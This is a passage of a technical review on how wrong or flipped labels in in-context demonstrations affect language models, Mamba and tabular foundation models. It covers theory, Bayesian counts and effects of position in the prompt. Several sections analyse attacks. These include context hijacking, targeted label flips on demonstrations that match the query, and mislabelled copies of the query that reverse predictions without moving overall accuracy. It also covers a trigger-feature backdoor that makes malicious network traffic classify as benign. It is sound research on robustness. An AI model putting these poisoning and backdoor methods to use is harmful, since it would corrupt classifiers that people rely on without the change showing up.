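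These models seem to form an answer based on the prior first, and attention to the demonstrations then overrides it. Halawi and colleagues also found that when they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" and gave incorrect demonstrations, the early layers did no better than chance. This fits that account, because a prior about the meaning of "positive" doesn't help a model choose between A and B.

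### Inverted labels in eight open models

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that small models cannot learn reversed labels from a prompt. The study tested eight open models, ranging from 1 to 12 billion parameters, using prompts with up to eight reversed-label demonstrations. The eight tasks covered sentiment, topic, hate speech, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. The main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task.

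This rate would be zero for any model, even one that followed the inverted labels perfectly. It counts predictions that match both the true label and the inverted label, which always differ.

The study's accuracy figures are more useful. The table gives them in percent for SST-2, counting the original label as correct, so a model that scores below 50% gives the inverted label more often than the original.

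| Model | No demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 90.5 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 48.9 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.1 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.6 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

With eight demonstrations, the base Llama model gave the inverted answer 63% of the time, and 59% of the time on IMDB, another set of film reviews. A model of this size can therefore follow reversed labels to some extent, which contradicts Krishna Kumar's conclusion. Accuracy was still falling at eight demonstrations, so longer prompts would probably have reversed more answers.

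Results differ on tasks with more classes. On news articles with four possible topics, the instruction-tuned Llama model chose the true topic 44% of the time, the demonstrated wrong topic 21% and one of the other two 35%. If its errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong topics, 19% of its answers would have matched the demonstrated one. The inverted labels mostly caused errors without teaching the model the new rule. Eight demonstrations contain only two examples of each topic on average, far fewer than in the prompts that led GPT-J to adopt the permuted labels.

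### Model size and training

The best-known result on model size comes from Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 demonstrations per class, then averaged accuracy over six two-class datasets, counting the original labels as correct. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped, while small models hardly changed their answers. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with scale.

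Model size alone cannot explain Wei and colleagues' results. The largest GPT-3 model has about 175 billion parameters, but its accuracy fell only to the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues group it with the "small" models because it behaved like those models, which makes the link with size partly circular. The base Llama model in the table above is about a twentieth the size of that GPT-3 model, yet its accuracy on SST-2 fell below 50% with half as many demonstrations in the whole prompt as Wei and colleagues used for each class.

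Training after pretraining also matters. With all labels flipped, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, whereas the instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, did not fall below guessing at any size. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) partly reversed this effect of instruction tuning by fine-tuning models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels. The symbol-tuned models followed flipped labels much better than instruction-tuned ones, although their fine-tuning included no flipped labels. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar contrast on a navigation puzzle with "Yes" and "No" exchanged, where prompting alone did badly and fine-tuning on prompts with demonstrations did much better.

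Later work mostly supports a trend with model size but not a sharp threshold. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) used 16 demonstrations and found that flipped labels affected larger models more in several model families, with and without instruction tuning. Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that small models ignore flipped labels.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, provide a cleaner comparison by measuring four sizes of the open model family Qwen3. Each prompt had twelve demonstrations and appeared in two versions, one with natural label words such as "animal" and "food" and one with those words swapped. In both versions, they counted the demonstrated label as correct and defined the margin as its log-probability minus the other label's.

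Comparing the two versions lets us separate the influence of the demonstrations, R, from the influence of the words' meaning, P. Both influences favour the same answer when the labels are natural, so the margin is R + P. When the labels are exchanged, the two influences favour opposite answers, so the margin is R − P.

| Parameters | R (demonstrations) | P (word meaning) | Margin with exchanged labels |
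|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

Larger models have a stronger prior, but the influence of the demonstrations grows faster with model size. A margin of +1.05 makes the exchanged label about 2.9 times as probable as the ordinary one. At 0.6 billion parameters, the influences of the prior and the demonstrations almost cancel.

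Gao and Gao also removed attention heads one at a time and found some that reduce the influence of word meaning. The combined effect of these heads rose from 1.7 in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest, and the margin for exchanged labels rose with it. Four model sizes are too few to prove that these heads cause the trend.

In the 4-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning multiplied both influences by about 2.5, to R = 7.30 and P = 6.75. The balance between them hardly changed, so instruction tuning doesn't always shift a model toward its prior the way it did with Flan-PaLM. All these models are small by 2026 standards, and the trend may not continue in the largest ones.

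### Counting wrong labels with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a simple account of how a prior and a set of labels could combine. Suppose that a model considers two tasks, ordinary sentiment classification and its reverse. It assumes that each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. A label that fits the ordinary task is then (1 − η)/η times as probable under that task as under the reverse. After a labels that fit the ordinary task and b that contradict it,

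odds of the ordinary task = prior odds × ((1 − η)/η)^(a − b).

The noise rate η is the model's assumption and may differ from α, the share of demonstrations that are actually corrupted.

With prior odds of 99 to 1 and η = 0.2, each label changes the odds by a factor of 4. A surplus of three wrong labels over correct ones leaves odds of 99/64, or about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the ordinary task. A surplus of four leaves 99/256, or about 0.4 to 1, and the prediction reverses. The required surplus depends heavily on how far the model trusts labels:

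| Assumed noise rate η | Factor per label | Surplus needed at 99 to 1 | Surplus needed at 9,999 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 12 | 23 |
| 0.45 | 1.22 | 23 | 46 |

Taking logarithms turns the formula into an equal-weight vote in which the prior counts as extra votes, log 99/log 4 or about 3.3 in the example. Reversing the prediction then takes four wrong labels out of four, six out of eight, 12 out of 20 or 52 out of 100. The prior therefore protects a short prompt well, but in a long one the share of wrong labels needed to reverse the prediction is again close to one half.

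This calculation can reproduce the small effect of random labels if the prior is strong enough. When 16 labels are chosen by coin toss, wrong labels outnumber correct ones by at least four in 23% of prompts, which is enough to overturn prior odds of 99 to 1 at η = 0.2. At 9,999 to 1, only about 4% of prompts would reverse the answer. But 16 wrong labels out of 16 would overturn either prior. The calculation can explain models that keep most of their performance even then only if η is close to one half, which means that the models treat the labels as almost uninformative.

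Gao and Gao's R and P add like the logarithms in Bayes' rule. For the 8-billion-parameter model, P = 2.85 corresponds to prior odds of about 17 to 1. Dividing R = 3.90 equally among the twelve demonstrations gives a factor of 1.38 per label, or η ≈ 0.42. The smallest model's factor is 1.09, or η ≈ 0.48. On this reading, larger models give each label more weight. The conversion is rough because R and P are averages over many prompts, and P may differ from the prior the model has without demonstrations.

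*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tested a belief-updating model on financial news with three sentiment labels. The belief-updating model predicted how much probability a language model would give to flipped labels as the experimenters changed the number of demonstrations and steered the network's activations. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the observed probabilities on held-out data. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) likewise interprets a language model's adaptation to flipped labels as Bayesian updating of the next token's probabilities. A close fit describes the language model's behaviour, but other computations could produce the same curve.

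Like the simplest vote, this count weights every demonstration equally and assumes that errors are independent. Real prompts and models can violate both assumptions.

The formula also simplifies by fixing the noise rate η in advance, and so predicts that confidence keeps growing with more demonstrations. If the noise rate is unknown, no number of demonstrations can rule out an ordinary task with mostly wrong labels, so the model's confidence levels off. Kossen and colleagues observed such a plateau.

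Liu raises a more basic objection about the list of possible tasks. Qwen3-8B was 42% accurate when seven of eight demonstrations had the wrong answer as their label and 0% accurate when all eight did. In another experiment, Liu labelled the demonstrations with a mixture of five nonsense words. Four models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the right answer, although a Bayesian learner should supposedly treat varied nonsense as uninformative.

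A Bayesian account could explain both results by adding rules. One might be "always give the same label". If this rule allows 1% exceptions, removing the only exception makes the labels 99 times as probable under it, which could produce a sudden drop. A rule such as "answer with one of the words shown" would explain the nonsense labels. But a theory that needs a new rule for each result predicts little in advance, so Liu's experiments still weaken the two-task version.

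### Context hijacking and depth

Li, Zhang and colleagues analyse context hijacking, an attack in which copies of one boundary demonstration with the opposite label compete with the model's prior. The only sensible standard is whether the model still gives the true answer, because there is no reversed task to learn.

The theory represents the prior as the starting point for gradient descent. A linear transformer with L layers can take L steps of gradient descent on the demonstrations' squared error, starting from any vector. If the training prompts have n demonstrations, the best starting vector points along the average task direction and the best step size is of order 1/(nL), so longer training prompts and more layers both make the steps smaller.

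The effect of N copies follows from a short calculation. Let x be the misleading input, in d dimensions, and y its label. Gradient descent moves the score for x towards y, and each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − N‖x‖²/(nL). The squared length ‖x‖² is about d, so after L steps the share of the original distance that remains is about

(1 − Nd/(nL))^L.

Li, Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 4.5 bounds the error by c₁ minus c₂ times this share, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants and the share is exact only up to constant and logarithmic factors. The bound applies when N is between order n/d^(3/2) and order n/d. It rises with the number of copies and falls with longer training prompts and greater depth.

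Depth helps because each step is proportional to the distance left, so many small steps move the score less than one large step. But the benefit is limited. If Nd/n = 0.5 and the hidden factors equal 1, the remaining share is 0.50 with one layer, 0.56 with two and 0.60 with eight, and it never exceeds 0.61. Doubling the length of the training prompts raises the share to 0.75 even with one layer. In experiments with linear transformers, longer training prompts also slowed the loss of accuracy as copies accumulated.

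Li, Zhang and colleagues found that deeper language models withstood more repetitions, both in the Rafael Nadal example and on average across four types of factual question. These models were trained on ordinary text rather than prompts of labelled vectors, so the results illustrate the theory but do not test its formula.

Larger models follow flipped labels more readily but are more resistant to hijacking, possibly because the prompts differ. Flipped-label prompts contain many different examples of one rule, while hijacking repeats a single example. The simple Bayesian count would treat eleven copies as eleven independent labels, although they contain little more information than one. A model could therefore learn more from varied demonstrations and still be less affected by repetition.

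## How often the query's pattern appears among the demonstrations

A wrong label can change a prediction only if its demonstration has weight in that prediction. The theorems that allow almost half the labels to be wrong apply to prompts in which about half the demonstrations or more influence every prediction. When only a few demonstrations resemble the query, the prediction depends on a small share of the prompt, and a few wrong labels in that share can determine it.

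### How attention picks out matching demonstrations

Li, Wang and colleagues analysed a transformer with one layer of softmax attention, followed by a small network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. In their data, a demonstration has a random label if it contains neither of the two patterns that determine the task's labels.

Training strengthens the relevant pattern in the query and in each demonstration until its length is of order √log M₁, where M₁ is the number of relevant patterns, while the response to everything else stays comparatively small. The attention score of a matching demonstration is the product of two such lengths, so it is of order log M₁. Softmax turns a score of C·log M₁ into a factor of M₁^C. By Corollary 4.3, the demonstrations that share the query's relevant pattern together receive all but about 1/M₁^C of the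 attention, for any constant C above 1.

Suppose there are six patterns, and a demonstration scores 3·log 6 if it matches the query's pattern and zero otherwise. In a prompt of 40 demonstrations with four matches, each match has a factor of 6³ = 216 and each of the other 36 has a factor of 1. The four matches receive 864/900, or 96%, of the attention, although they are a tenth of the demonstrations.

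The ReLU units then convert the labels into a prediction. One group responds to the direction that represents +1, another responds to the opposite direction, and the difference between them gives the prediction. With clean labels, even one matching demonstration can be enough. Theorem 3.3 assumes that at least a share φ of the demonstrations in the test prompt match the query, and it requires at least 1/(2φ) demonstrations, which is five when φ = 0.1. At that minimum length, a share φ is only half a demonstration, so the two conditions together guarantee only one match. Halving φ doubles the required length. Prompts for a three-layer GPT-2 model also had to be longer when fewer demonstrations matched.

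A further experiment compared the one-layer transformer with logistic regression, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour methods, all fitted to the same demonstrations. When about 20% of the demonstrations contained neither of the patterns that decide the label, the transformer had little advantage. At 40%, it needed the fewest demonstrations to reach a small error. All the random labels were on demonstrations that received negligible attention, so the experiment did not test wrong labels on demonstrations that influence the prediction.

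### The local corrupted fraction

Li, Wang and colleagues assume that every demonstration with a deciding pattern has the right label, so what follows about wrong labels among the matching demonstrations is an inference. If flipping a label leaves the attention weights unchanged, the matching demonstrations hold almost all the weight in roughly equal parts, and the prediction reverses when more than half of them have wrong labels. The reversal therefore depends on the local corrupted fraction, which is the share of matching demonstrations that are corrupted, and not on the corrupted fraction α of the whole prompt.

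In the prompt of 40 with four matches, flipping three of the four matching labels corrupts 7.5% of all the labels but 75% of those on matching demonstrations. Each match receives 24% of the attention, so the three wrong labels outweigh the correct one by 48 percentage points. The other 36 demonstrations share the remaining 4%, so their labels cannot reverse the result. In general, an attacker who can choose which labels to flip only needs α to exceed φ/2, which is 5% here.

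Random flips are much less dangerous. If three flips fall at random among the 40 demonstrations, all three hit matches in only 4 of the 9,880 possible cases, or 0.04%. Another 2.2% of cases hit two matches and produce a tie. The table compares independent flips at a rate of 0.2 with an attacker who spends every flip on a match:

| Matching demonstrations out of 40 | Wrong majority with random flips | Flips an attacker needs | Share of the prompt |
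|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 2 | 5% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 3 | 7.5% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 5 | 12.5% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 8 | 20% |

As more demonstrations match the query's pattern, the error from random label flips falls roughly exponentially, while the number of labels an attacker must flip to change the prediction grows only in proportion to the number of matches. Adding demonstrations that do not match the query does not help in either case.

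When a smaller share of the demonstrations match the query's pattern, the prompt also has to be longer to overcome random label noise. At a flip rate of 0.2, the majority-vote bound guarantees an error below 1% with 26 votes. If only a tenth of the demonstrations match, that takes a prompt of about 260 demonstrations, compared with five in the theorem for clean labels. The number of matches also varies by chance. If a prompt has 40 demonstrations and each matches with probability 0.1, then 1.5% of such prompts contain no match.

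To aim flips this way, the attacker must know which pattern the query will have. An attacker who doesn't know this can still pick one rare pattern and corrupt its few demonstrations. If queries follow the same distribution as the demonstrations, corrupting a pattern with φ = 0.1 makes the model wrong on every query with that pattern but doesn't affect the others, so the average zero-one error is about 10%.

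### When the share in the whole prompt is enough

Li, Lu and colleagues nevertheless state their guarantees for Mamba and linear transformers in terms of α alone. They assume the two deciding patterns are equally common, both in training and in the vote count, so about half the demonstrations share the query's pattern. Whether a demonstration is marked doesn't depend on its pattern, so in a long prompt the fraction of matching demonstrations that are corrupted is close to α.

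This shortcut needs both assumptions. Suppose α = 0.3 but all the corruption falls on one of the two patterns, with every affected label flipped. Then 60% of the demonstrations with that pattern are corrupted, and none of the others are. A plain vote fails on half the queries, although α is well below one half. If corruption stays random but the pattern share falls from 1/2 to 1/10, the prompt must be five times as long to provide the same number of votes.

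Attention can concentrate on matching demonstrations without softmax. Corollary 1 of the same paper shows that, in the linear attention part of a trained Mamba model, the scores of the matching demonstrations sum to at least a constant, while the other scores sum to at most a small number. Li, Lu and colleagues observed the same gap in the first layer of a three-layer Mamba model, and it widened during training. The corollary does not limit how negative the other scores can be, so demonstrations of the opposite class may still contribute.

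In Frei and Vardi's setting, the share of flipped labels in the whole prompt is enough for a different reason. The two clusters lie opposite each other and contribute to the same estimate of μ, so even a prompt with only negative demonstrations would let the model classify a positive query. The signal therefore doesn't depend on which labels an attacker flips.

Whether the prediction relies mainly on demonstrations from the query's own class depends more on the geometry of the classes than on the type of attention. If the two cluster centres were at right angles, Frei and Vardi's formula with W equal to the identity would give demonstrations from the other class a weight near zero, so the same linear model would rely almost entirely on the labels of demonstrations from the query's class.

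### Examples with partly wrong reasoning

The same issue arises in chain-of-thought prompting, where each example shows the reasoning steps between the input and the final answer, and the model generates such steps for the query. Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Nonlinear Transformers for Chain-of-Thought Inference*, proved how many examples a trained one-layer softmax transformer needs when some of the steps in the examples are wrong.

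Every step maps one pattern to another, and the errors follow fixed probabilities. Three quantities describe the test prompt:

- φ is the share of examples whose input has the same pattern as the query.
- τ is the probability that an example follows the correct path through all its steps, for the starting pattern where this is least likely.
- ρ measures how far the correct result leads at each step. It must be at least 1/(1 − ρ) times as probable as any wrong result.

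Theorem 2 guarantees that the model gets every step right if the test patterns overlap sufficiently with the training patterns and the prompt has at least on the order of log M/(φτρ)² examples, where M is the number of training patterns. At each step, the model puts nearly all its attention on the same step of the examples whose current pattern matches its own intermediate result. The correct result therefore only has to be the most common one among those examples at that step.

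For direct answers, without intermediate steps, Theorem 3 also requires that, for every input pattern, the correct final answer be the most common one among the examples. Otherwise, the error stays above a constant however long the prompt is. When the condition holds, the required prompt length has the same form as before, with τ and ρ calculated from the final answers.

A two-step case from the paper shows how the two methods can differ. There are two patterns, A and B. The correct path from A is to stay at A in the first step and move to B in the second. From B, it is to stay at B and then move to A. The examples take these steps with the following probabilities:

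| Current pattern | First step: to A | First step: to B | Second step: to A | Second step: to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The correct result is the more common one at every step, so a model that reasons step by step correctly goes from A to A to B. But an example that starts at A ends at B with a probability of only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, and at the wrong answer, A, with a probability of 0.56. Most of the wrong answers come from examples that went to B by mistake and then correctly followed the rule for B. A model that answers directly counts these examples toward A. A model that reasons step by step uses their second step only when it is at B, where that step is correct.

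In this case τ = 0.36 and ρ = 1/3, so the length factor 1/(φτρ)² is about 280 at φ = 0.5 and about 6,900 at φ = 0.1. Halving φ quadruples the required length, which is a steeper increase than in Theorem 3.3 for clean labels. The square may come from the proof, since a bound that treats all examples alike gives 1/φ², whereas counting votes among the matches alone would probably give growth closer to 1/φ. Longer chains also increase the required length. If each of five steps is right 60% of the time, 8% of the examples are right throughout, and 1/τ² is 165, compared with 2.8 for a single step.

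Experiments on synthetic three-step tasks agreed with both theorems. More examples were needed when φ, τ or ρ was small, and direct answers stayed poor at every prompt length when the correct final answer was not the most common one. These results compare two ways of using a model trained on step-by-step prompts, so a model trained to answer directly could behave differently. The errors are also random, and an attacker who chose which steps to corrupt could target the step where the correct result has the smallest lead over the wrong ones.

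### Mislabelled copies of the query in a table

Tabular foundation models are a strong test of whether local corruption matters, because their contexts contain thousands of labelled rows. If all the rows had similar weight, one wrong label would make no difference. Alparslan placed mislabelled copies of the query in such contexts, which is the most local corruption possible.

Alparslan tested one to five copies for each of 1,480 queries, in two-class tables with only numerical features and contexts of 432 to 2,400 rows. The table gives the percentage of originally correct predictions that the attack reversed, averaged over the datasets:

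| Mislabelled copies | TabICLv2 | TabPFN-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 65 |
| 2 | 79 | 90 |
| 3 | 94 | 97 |
| 4 | 97 | 99 |
| 5 | 99 | 99 |

Three copies in a context of 2,400 rows give α = 0.125%. Correctly labelled copies reversed only one correct prediction in the study. A single such copy corrected 79% of TabICLv2's originally wrong predictions and 84% of TabPFN's. Predictions for other rows hardly changed under attack, with an average shift in ROC-AUC of at most 0.001, so checking overall performance would not reveal the attack.

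Correctly labelled duplicates provide more direct evidence of a local vote. Seventeen of the queries already had at least one exact duplicate with the right label in the context. Adding one mislabelled copy of the query reversed none of their predictions. Adding five reversed some, but only for queries with at most three correctly labelled duplicates. For queries with several hundred, the models still gave the right label a probability of at least 99%.

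*TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same resistance to test whether a private record is in a model's context. The test counts how many mislabelled copies of the record it takes to reverse the prediction. It should take more copies if the record is already present with its true label. On average over five datasets, the test identified 29.7% of the records that were present while wrongly flagging 1% of those that were absent.

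The effect of one copy varied widely between datasets. It reversed every correct prediction of both models on two datasets and none on another. On the puma8NH dataset, two copies reversed all of TabPFN's correct predictions, while three reversed only 12% of TabICLv2's. The number of similar genuine rows may explain some of this variation, but Alparslan did not test this. The two models were mostly vulnerable on the same datasets, but the ranking of datasets by vulnerability was nearly unrelated for CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, so the data alone cannot explain the differences.

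In conventional models trained on the altered tables, one copy reversed between 1.8% (logistic regression) and 98.7% (random forest) of correct predictions, with CatBoost at 52%. Logistic regression fits one boundary to all the rows, much as Frei and Vardi's classifier averages all its demonstrations, so a single row has little influence. Logistic regression was also the least accurate model on clean data, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.885 compared with about 0.96 for the two foundation models. Giving nearby rows more weight can improve accuracy, but it also gives a forged neighbour more influence over the prediction.

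These percentages may not apply more widely, because Alparslan kept only datasets on which both foundation models reached a ROC-AUC of at least 0.8. A search for duplicates of the query found every copy and wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary rows, but it would miss a row that merely resembles the query.

### How one row changes the weight of others

The local vote assumed that a wrong label leaves the attention weights unchanged. TabPFN's weights, which Alparslan could read directly, show that this is only partly true. TabPFN-3.5 predicts by a weighted vote over the labels of the rows. The table gives the average split of the vote, in percent, for predictions that the attack reversed:

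| Mislabelled copies | Copies | Genuine rows of the wrong class | Rows of the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 45 | 23 |
| 3 | 72 | 24 | 4 |

Before the one-copy attack, the wrong class had 11% of the vote for the same queries. If the copy had taken 31% and left the rest divided as before, the wrong class would have reached about 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.11 = 39%, too little to reverse an average prediction. But genuine rows of the wrong class also gained weight, so one wrong label can do more damage than its own weight suggests.

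The number of effective votes, 1/Σwᵢ², is still small. If one row has a weight of 0.31, there are at most about ten effective votes, out of as many as 2,400 rows. The selection is much narrower than in the theory of Li, Wang and colleagues, where all demonstrations with the query's pattern count about equally. In a real table, the matching group seems to be the rows closest to the query rather than the whole class.

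TabICLv2 reaches its answer differently. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that a simple rule reproduces most of its predictions. The rule averages the model's internal vectors for each class and assigns the query to the class with the nearest average. Its accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 86.4% for the full model. The rule seems robust to a wrong label, because one mislabeled row barely moves an average over hundreds of rows.

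In Alparslan's experiment, the query's vector moved much more than the class averages. When one copy reversed the prediction, the vector's cosine similarity to its original direction fell to 0.78, while that of the class averages stayed at 0.998 or above. TabICLv2 computes the query's vector by attention to the labelled rows, so a copy can pull the vector towards the wrong class before the model compares it with the averages. The rule is only an approximation under attack, since about a quarter of the queries whose predictions were reversed by one copy were still closer to the average of the right class.

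### Flips spread across the table

When wrong labels do not target a particular query, the same kinds of models lose much less accuracy. Biloš and colleagues flipped the labels of the rows that were closest on average to all the others. Across 24 datasets, this lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points for TabPFNv2, 3.3 for TabICLv2 and 2.8 for Mitra. Wrong labels placed at the centre of a class lowered accuracy by 0.3 points or less. These figures are averages over all test rows, so the predictions for a few rows could still have reversed completely.

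Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, relabelled malicious network traffic as benign in contexts of 2,000 rows, with equal numbers of each class. Accuracy on one of their two datasets was as follows:

| Rate of relabelling | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 10% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 98.9% | 88.2% |

At 20%, TabICL's accuracy also varied between trials, with a standard deviation of 7 points. All the wrong labels are on malicious rows, so the corrupted fraction within that class is twice the fraction in the whole context. If the 20% refers to the whole context, as it does in the paper's backdoor experiment, 40% of the malicious rows are mislabeled. That is close to the point where a vote among them would fail, which may explain why TabICL's accuracy drops at 20%.

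In Nassiri and colleagues' backdoor experiment, the attacker set some features of a few context rows to an extreme value and labelled these rows benign. Malicious queries then contained the same extreme values. With 10 of 2,000 rows altered, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of these queries as benign and TabICL 99.7%. Accuracy on ordinary queries stayed above 99% even with 400 altered rows.

The altered rows are only 0.5% of the context, but they are the only ones that share the query's most conspicuous feature, the attacker's mark, and they all have the attacker's label. If the models match rows by this mark, the corrupted fraction among the matching rows is 100%. An attacker who can put the mark in the query as well makes the corrupted demonstrations the closest matches. The Mamba theory of Li, Lu and colleagues does not cover this case, because its query has no mark.

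## Where the corrupted demonstration stands in the prompt

The local corrupted fraction does not depend on the order of the demonstrations. This does not matter if the model's answer is also independent of order. In most language models, however, order affects the answer, so a wrong label that is harmless at one position in the prompt can change the answer at another.

### Why one-layer linear attention ignores order

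In Frei and Vardi's classifier, demonstration i adds yᵢxᵢᵀWx/N to the score. This term depends on the demonstration's content, the query and the prompt length, but not on the demonstration's position, so shuffling the demonstrations doesn't change the score. Shuffling doesn't change the prediction of one layer of softmax attention either if its inputs contain no position information, because the sum that normalises the weights is also independent of order.

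An exact error bound for such a model therefore cannot depend on the positions of the corrupted demonstrations. The theorem that Li, Lu and colleagues proved for linear transformers includes α and the prompt length but not these positions. This omission matters only when we apply the theorem to a model that responds to order.

### Causal masks and position encodings

GPT-style models use a causal mask, which lets each column of the prompt attend only to itself and earlier columns. With a single layer, the mask doesn't affect the answer, because the query comes last and can attend to everything. With more layers, it does, because the demonstrations have already changed by attending to one another, and the early ones had fewer others to attend to.

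Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, worked out the consequences for linear attention on regression tasks. They set the attention matrices by hand so that each layer performs one step of gradient descent. If all demonstrations can attend to one another, the layers improve a single weight vector and bring it to the least-squares solution, which does not depend on order. Under a causal mask, each position j has its own vector wⱼ, fitted only to the demonstrations up to j. With enough layers, these vectors satisfy

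wⱼ = wⱼ₋₁ + (yⱼ − wⱼ₋₁ᵀxⱼ)·xⱼ/‖xⱼ‖².

This is online gradient descent, which takes the demonstrations one at a time and corrects the vector after each. The last correction makes the vector fit the last demonstration exactly, even if its label is wrong, so the model repeats that label for a query that closely resembles the demonstration. Ding and colleagues prove that this solution may stay worse than least squares no matter how many demonstrations the prompt has.

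The same mask can also favour the beginning of the prompt. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, analysed softmax attention without residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Without them, each layer replaces each column with a weighted average of that column and the earlier ones. The first column influences the query both directly and through all the others, and its share of the total influence approaches 100% as layers are added.

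The table illustrates both effects for five demonstrations that match the query equally well, giving each one's share of the total weight in percent. In the gradient-descent row, every input equals 1 and the step size is 1. In the averaging row, each column attends equally to everything visible to it, except that the query does not attend to itself.

| Model | 1st (farthest from query) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th (nearest) |
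|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Two causal layers, gradient descent | 14 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 26 |
| Two causal layers, averaging | 46 | 26 | 16 | 9 | 4 |

Each later demonstration weakens the earlier ones in gradient descent by subtracting what they already explain, but strengthens them in averaging by passing them on. Under averaging, flipping the first two labels reverses the prediction, while flipping the last three does not.

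Real transformers also have residual connections, and most have position encodings. ALiBi, for example, lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two columns. RoPE rotates the vectors by an angle that grows with position, so that the score depends on distance. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that, under mild conditions, causal masks shift influence towards the start of the prompt, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favour recent columns shift it towards the end.

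In the pretrained models that Herasimchyk and colleagues studied, these forces often combined into a U shape, with the least influence in the middle. Their predicted profiles were an average distance of 0.09 from the measured influence, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory. They measured the influence of ordinary text, not of wrong labels, but their results suggest that a corrupted demonstration usually does the least harm in the middle of the prompt.

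### How a gate favours recent demonstrations

A gate can break the symmetry between demonstrations within a single layer. Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Gating is Weighting* that one layer of gated linear attention, a family that includes Mamba, multiplies each demonstration's contribution by the gates of all later columns. Each gate depends on the content of its column, so one demonstration can change the weight of every demonstration before it.

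The gate that Li, Lu and colleagues analyse suppresses marked demonstrations and weights clean ones by their position. By their Corollary 2, the gate weight of the j-th nearest clean demonstration to the query is at least of order 1/2^(j−1). The base is 2 because, early in training, the gate's input stays negative for clean demonstrations, so the sigmoid's output is below one half and each later clean demonstration leaves more than half of the earlier weight in place. This is a lower bound, so the weights could fall more slowly. In a three-layer Mamba model, the measured gate values of clean demonstrations fell roughly exponentially with distance from the query.

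Suppose the weights halve exactly and five unmarked demonstrations all match the query. Starting with the nearest, their weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.063 and 0.031. Flipping the nearest label puts a weight of 0.5 on the wrong label and 0.469 on the right one, so the prediction is wrong even though four of the five demonstrations are labeled correctly. Flipping the farthest label only lowers the margin from 0.969 to 0.906.

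With exact halving, the nearest match outweighs all the others together, however many there are. The model therefore repeats that match's label, and a longer prompt does not reduce the error from random flips. A slower decline would help somewhat. If each column removed a fifth of the earlier weight instead of half, a long prompt would have about nine effective votes instead of three, but further demonstrations would not raise that number. Mamba's guarantee avoids this problem by assuming that every unmarked label is correct, so one nearby match is enough.

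An attacker who can change the last demonstration's input could do more by raising its σ. If σ rises to 0.99, all earlier demonstrations keep only 1% of their weight. The guarantee doesn't cover this attack either, because it applies only to marks that close the gate.

### Placing marked demonstrations near the query

If the trained gate removed marked demonstrations completely, their position would not matter. Li, Lu and colleagues tested this on prompts of eight SST-2 film reviews, with marks in three quarters of them (α = 0.75). They placed the marked reviews farthest from the query, at random or closest to it:

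| Model | Farthest | Random | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 74.10% | 73.86% | 71.95% |
| Linear attention | 70.18% | 69.98% | 69.82% |

Mamba loses about two points when the marked reviews stand next to the query, but still does better than linear attention. The linear model's accuracy varies by only 0.4 points, as we would expect from a model that ignores order. Because a quarter of the training demonstrations had marks, the theorem for Mamba covers α below 0.25 when training and test prompts are of equal length, so this test lies well outside the guarantee.

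The effect was much larger on synthetic data. With three layers and α = 0.5, the accuracies were:

| Model | Farthest | Random | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 99.7% | 99.7% | 82.7% |
| Linear attention | 93.7% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| Softmax attention | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

In another experiment, with 30-dimensional data instead of 72-dimensional, Mamba fell from 99.8% to 73.3%.

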